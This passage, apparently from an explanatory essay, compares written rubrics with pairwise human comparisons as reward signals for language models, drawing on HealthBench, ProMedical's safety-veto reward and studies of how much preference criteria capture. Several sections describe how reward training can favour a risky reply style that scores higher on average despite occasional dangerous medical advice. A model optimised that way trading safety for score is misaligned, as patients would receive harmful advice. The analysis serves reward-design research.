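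But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of. Suppose a model adds "Take two extra blood pressure tablets while you wait" to the ambulance reply. The reply would still score 1.00, although the tablets could lower his blood pressure dangerously. A doctor comparing the two versions would reject the longer one without needing a rule about extra tablets.

Adding up points also lets good advice offset dangerous advice. If the ambulance reply ended with "Cancel the ambulance if an antacid helps", it would score (20 − 10) / 20 = 0.50. The reply "Get to a hospital straight away", which is incomplete but safe, scores only 0.15.

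### HealthBench and ProMedical

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applied rubrics to medicine on a large scale. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians worked on the criteria. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, which matters because calling an ambulance is right for a 58-year-old man with chest pain but wrong for a 20-year-old whose chest aches after push-ups.

HealthBench is a test, but developers can also train models on similar criteria. InfiMed-ORBIT, for example, is a training method that draws on about 5,000 HealthBench rubrics. Developers who do this need a different test afterwards, because a higher HealthBench score might show only that the model has learned what HealthBench rewards.

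Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProMedical* that deducting points, as HealthBench does, lets training trade safety for usefulness. Their team at Xunfei Healthcare Technology, a Chinese company, collected about 52,000 medical requests and had three language models answer them. Gemini 3 Pro wrote criteria for each request. Medical professionals corrected batches of 500, and the corrected criteria served as examples for the next round. Experts eventually approved 96.4 percent of what Gemini wrote.

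GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the criteria and matched human experts 93.2 percent of the time. About 19 percent of its errors occurred because the criteria were unclear about when a reply's opening sentence counts as answering the question.

ProMedical's score has three parts. Main proficiency (S₁) is the weighted share of essential criteria that an answer meets, from 0 to 1. The bonus (S₂) counts extra qualities such as empathy. The safety veto (S₃) counts serious violations, such as dangerous advice or severe fabrications. Of two answers, the one with fewer violations ranks higher. Proficiency matters only if the answers tie on violations, and the bonus only if they also tie on proficiency.

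For reinforcement learning, the researchers combine the three parts into one reward:

r = clip(S₁ + α·S₂, 0, 1 + β) − λ·S₃

The clip keeps the first part between 0 and 1 + β, where β leaves room for a bonus when proficiency is already perfect. The penalty λ is at least 1 + β, so no amount of proficiency can make up for a violation. With β = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, the reply that suggests cancelling the ambulance scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 before any bonus and now ranks below "Get to a hospital straight away".

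This doesn't guarantee a safe model, because training maximises the average reward. Suppose one style of reply earns 0.6 and never breaks a safety rule, while another earns 0.9 before penalties but breaks a rule one time in ten. With λ = 1.5, the riskier style averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.75, so training favours it. The hospital would need a λ above 3 for training to favour the safe style.

### Does ProMedical beat ordinary pairwise training?

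According to ProMedical's abstract, training Qwen3 8B with its rewards improved the model's overall accuracy by 22.3 percent and its safety by 21.7 percent. In the results, however, these figures match the gap between ProMedical's reward model and the untrained Qwen3 8B when both judge other models' answers. They don't measure how much training improved a model's own answers.

On 230 pairs that tested safety, the reward model picked the safer answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for GPT-5. But the reward model had an advantage, because the same process produced the criteria for its training and for the test.

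A fairer comparison uses an existing medical preference dataset, UltraMedical. Geng and colleagues relabelled its pairs with several kinds of criteria and trained Qwen3 8B on each version:

| Training data | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original preference labels | 80.5 |
| Labels from *Rubrics as Rewards* criteria | 79.0 |
| Labels from ProMedical criteria | 81.9 |
| The same labels, with the criteria added to the input | 82.3 |
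| A separate label for each ProMedical criterion | 83.6 |

The full method added about 3 points to ordinary pairwise training, and better labels alone added 1.4. Labels from the *Rubrics as Rewards* criteria did slightly worse than the original labels, so written criteria alone are not enough. When the researchers also gave the rubric writer medical literature and guidelines, the score for separate labels rose to 84.3.

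Geng and colleagues report larger effects on their own test. Their full reward model scored 90.3 for safety, but the score fell to 81.3 without criteria in the input and to 82.7 when an ordinary penalty replaced the veto. They also trained language models with these rewards. The model trained with separate criteria scored 90.3 for safety, compared with 81.5 for the one trained with a single blended score.

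The language-model result needs checking because that model's scores for proficiency, excellence and safety are identical to the reward model's to two decimal places. Two systems that do different jobs are unlikely to match so exactly, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

### How much of a preference can people put into words?

Rubrics can replace comparisons only if someone can state what people prefer. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on choices people had already made, such as accepting a scientific paper, merging code or voting for a joke on Reddit. They divided their dataset of 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts into 42 prediction tasks.

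For each task, they compared three predictors:

- Programs checked features such as whether code passed its tests.
- A combined predictor used programs together with written criteria, which a language model graded.
- A full model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned from the texts and the judgements themselves, with the criterion scores as extra input.

They measured each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the preference that criteria capture is

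share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria account for 57 percent of the full model's gain (0.165 / 0.292). Spangher and colleagues call the rest the articulability gap.

Written criteria captured at least 85 percent of the preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks varied more widely, with gaps of up to 28 percent in coding and 26 percent in mathematics. Programs alone captured between 13 and 80 percent. On a mathematics forum, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer would be accepted (an AUC of at most 0.55), while written criteria, such as whether the argument was brief and clear,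 reached about 0.65.

A share of 85 percent means that the criteria capture 85 percent of the full model's improvement in AUC over chance, not that they predict 85 percent of choices. In the story task, even the full model ranks about a fifth of pairs wrongly, and the share excludes whatever that model can't predict. If a better model reached an AUC of 0.85, the same criteria would capture only 47 percent of its improvement over chance (0.165 / 0.35).

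### What the gap measure assumes

The measure assumes that the researchers found nearly all the useful criteria. They searched with four automated methods and drew on a collection of 53,413 existing criteria. They then estimated how much they had missed with a technique that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If the last round of searching raised the AUC by G, and a fraction μ of its suggestions were new, the value of the missing criteria is at most about

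G × μ / (1 − μ)

If the last round added 0.004 to the AUC and 20 percent of its suggestions were new, the estimated gain from further rounds would be 0.004 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.001. In the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668.

The estimate depends on finding the most valuable criteria first. That is a risky assumption in medicine, where one rule about a rare drug interaction may matter more than a dozen about clear writing. Also, no expert wrote a rubric for this study, and a doctor or lawyer might capture more than the automated search did.

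The full model could also inflate the gap by using clues unrelated to quality, such as a story's posting time. Spangher and colleagues looked for these clues and removed or corrected for them. Stronger graders would have raised the AUC by at most 0.031, and more elaborate ways of combining the criteria did not help.

Two people who read texts with a large gap could often say what was good about them, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea, so the gap includes some qualities that people can name. The criterion "contains an original idea" is easy to write down, but a grader can't apply it reliably without knowing what others in the field have already written.

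The gap also depended on who judged. Preferences were easiest to put into words when experts had selected the best work and hardest when the public had voted, and the gap tended to grow with the number of judges. If this holds in medicine, a hospital will find it easier to write down the preferences of a panel of doctors than those of thousands of patients. But none of the 42 tasks came from medicine, advertising or personal finance. Votes also measure popularity, and the most popular answer to a question about chest pain may not be the safest.

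The preferences that written criteria miss can affect which text a system selects. When the full model and the criteria picked different scientific papers, the full model picked the more cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria did. For mathematics answers, it picked the accepted one only 1.4 times as often. Spangher and colleagues suspect that training on criteria would push a model away from preferences that nobody has written down. But their evidence comes from ranking finished texts, and they did not train a language model on scores from either the full model or the criteria.

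### Finding criteria in existing comparisons

A developer who already has comparisons can try to recover the criteria behind them. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) does this with 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena. The researchers told GPT-4o which answer each person had chosen and asked for the likely reasons. GPT-4o produced 4,469 differently worded preferences, then grouped them into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1 percent of the data. Clarity was the most common, in 48 percent of comparisons, followed by thoroughness in 39 percent and accuracy in 29 percent.

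The 21 categories cover over 89 percent of the preferences that GPT-4o named, but the study did not test how well they predict people's choices. When fifty people later judged why others had chosen an answer, they selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70 percent of the time and "other reason" about 8 percent of the time. GPT-4o's reasons are therefore plausible, but the original users may have had different ones.

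The 1 percent cut-off would be dangerous in a medical rubric because it removes any category that appears in fewer than about 183 comparisons. Only 3.5 percent of the data, or about 640 comparisons, concerned health, so a category that applied only to health would have to appear in about 29 percent of those to be kept. The cut-off could easily remove a category such as "sends emergencies to hospital".

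A list like this is more useful as a first draft for experts, who can add rare dangers and decide which criteria take priority. For example, the 21 categories include both thoroughness and conciseness, but no rule for when to favor one over the other.

The categories can also help select training pairs. Vodrahalli and colleagues used DPO to train two models on pairs from one category at a time, and performance improved significantly for nearly 40 percent of the categories. Training on the pairs labelled "concise" shortened answers by 60 percent.

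### How much do written principles leave to the judge?

Even with a complete list of principles, someone has to decide how to apply them. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this latitude discretion and compare it to that of judges. They used 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and two public datasets of human preferences about safety. For each pair of responses in the datasets, GPT-4o decided which response followed each principle better, if either did.

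Principles favoured different responses in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured a response or all those that did favoured the same one. Even when the principles agreed on a response, the human judges chose the alternative 28.9 percent of the time in one dataset and 14.4 percent in the other.

Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. A single principle counts as a consensus if the other 20 don't apply, and GPT-4o may have misapplied that principle. A human judge may also have noticed a problem that the list didn't cover, as a doctor would with the extra blood pressure tablets.

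When principles conflicted, no single principle always determined which response people chose. If a clinic lists accuracy, referral to experts and reassurance without ranking them, each judge will therefore apply their own priorities to the case of the woman with the sudden headache. ProMedical's fixed order settles some of these conflicts in advance, although someone still has to decide what counts as a violation.

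Comparisons don't reliably pass on priorities either. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each one won, then counted how many pairs of principles a model ranked in the opposite order from people. On the first dataset, the reward models they had trained on human choices reversed 14 to 21 percent of pairs. The language models they then trained with those reward models reversed 44 to 71 percent, while a random ranking would reverse 50 percent on average. The researchers tested the language models by asking which of two responses was better, so the responses these models write themselves might follow people's priorities more closely.

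### Using criteria and comparisons together

Criteria are easier to inspect and correct than comparisons. If the rules on health claims change, an advertiser can edit one line and have the grader rescore its old adverts, whereas comparisons would need new labels. Specific criteria may also make experts more consistent. The physicians who checked ProMedical's test answers had a weighted kappa of 0.88, far higher than in the studies where physicians chose between whole answers. But they were given the criteria, and might have disagreed about which ones to include. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to use where experts have no settled guideline.

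Comparisons are more useful when experts can recognise a good answer but can't fully describe it, or when nobody has foreseen a mistake. Spangher and colleagues suggest measuring the gap for each task and relying on rubrics where it is small.

Much of ProMedical's advantage came from combining the two methods. Its reward model learns from comparisons, but each comparison concerns one criterion, c:

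P(A preferred to B | x, c) = σ(r(x, A, c) − r(x, B, c))

Suppose one reply to the saver with £9,000 asks about his debts but explains charges badly, and another explains charges well but doesn't ask about his debts. Comparing them on each criterion separately gives two labels, one favouring each reply, rather than one overall winner. A reward model can then learn to reward both asking about debts and explaining charges well.

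Another option is to write the criteria and learn their weights from people's choices, as Nath and colleagues did for summaries of product reviews. A bank could also use criteria only to reject replies, such as those that promise investment returns, and let a reward model trained on advisers' comparisons rank the rest.

Comparisons can also show where a rubric is incomplete. Suppose a hospital sets aside 400 pairs of replies that doctors have compared. The reply with the higher rubric score matches the doctors' choice in 280 pairs, and a reward model trained on other comparisons matches it in 320. Using accuracy in place of AUC, the rubric achieves (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 67 percent of the reward model's improvement over chance. The hospital can then ask the doctors about the 120 pairs where the rubric scores didn't match their choice. If they say that a reply missed a warning sign, that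 belongs in the rubric. If they can only say that it would have frightened the patient, more comparisons are probably the better way to teach the difference.
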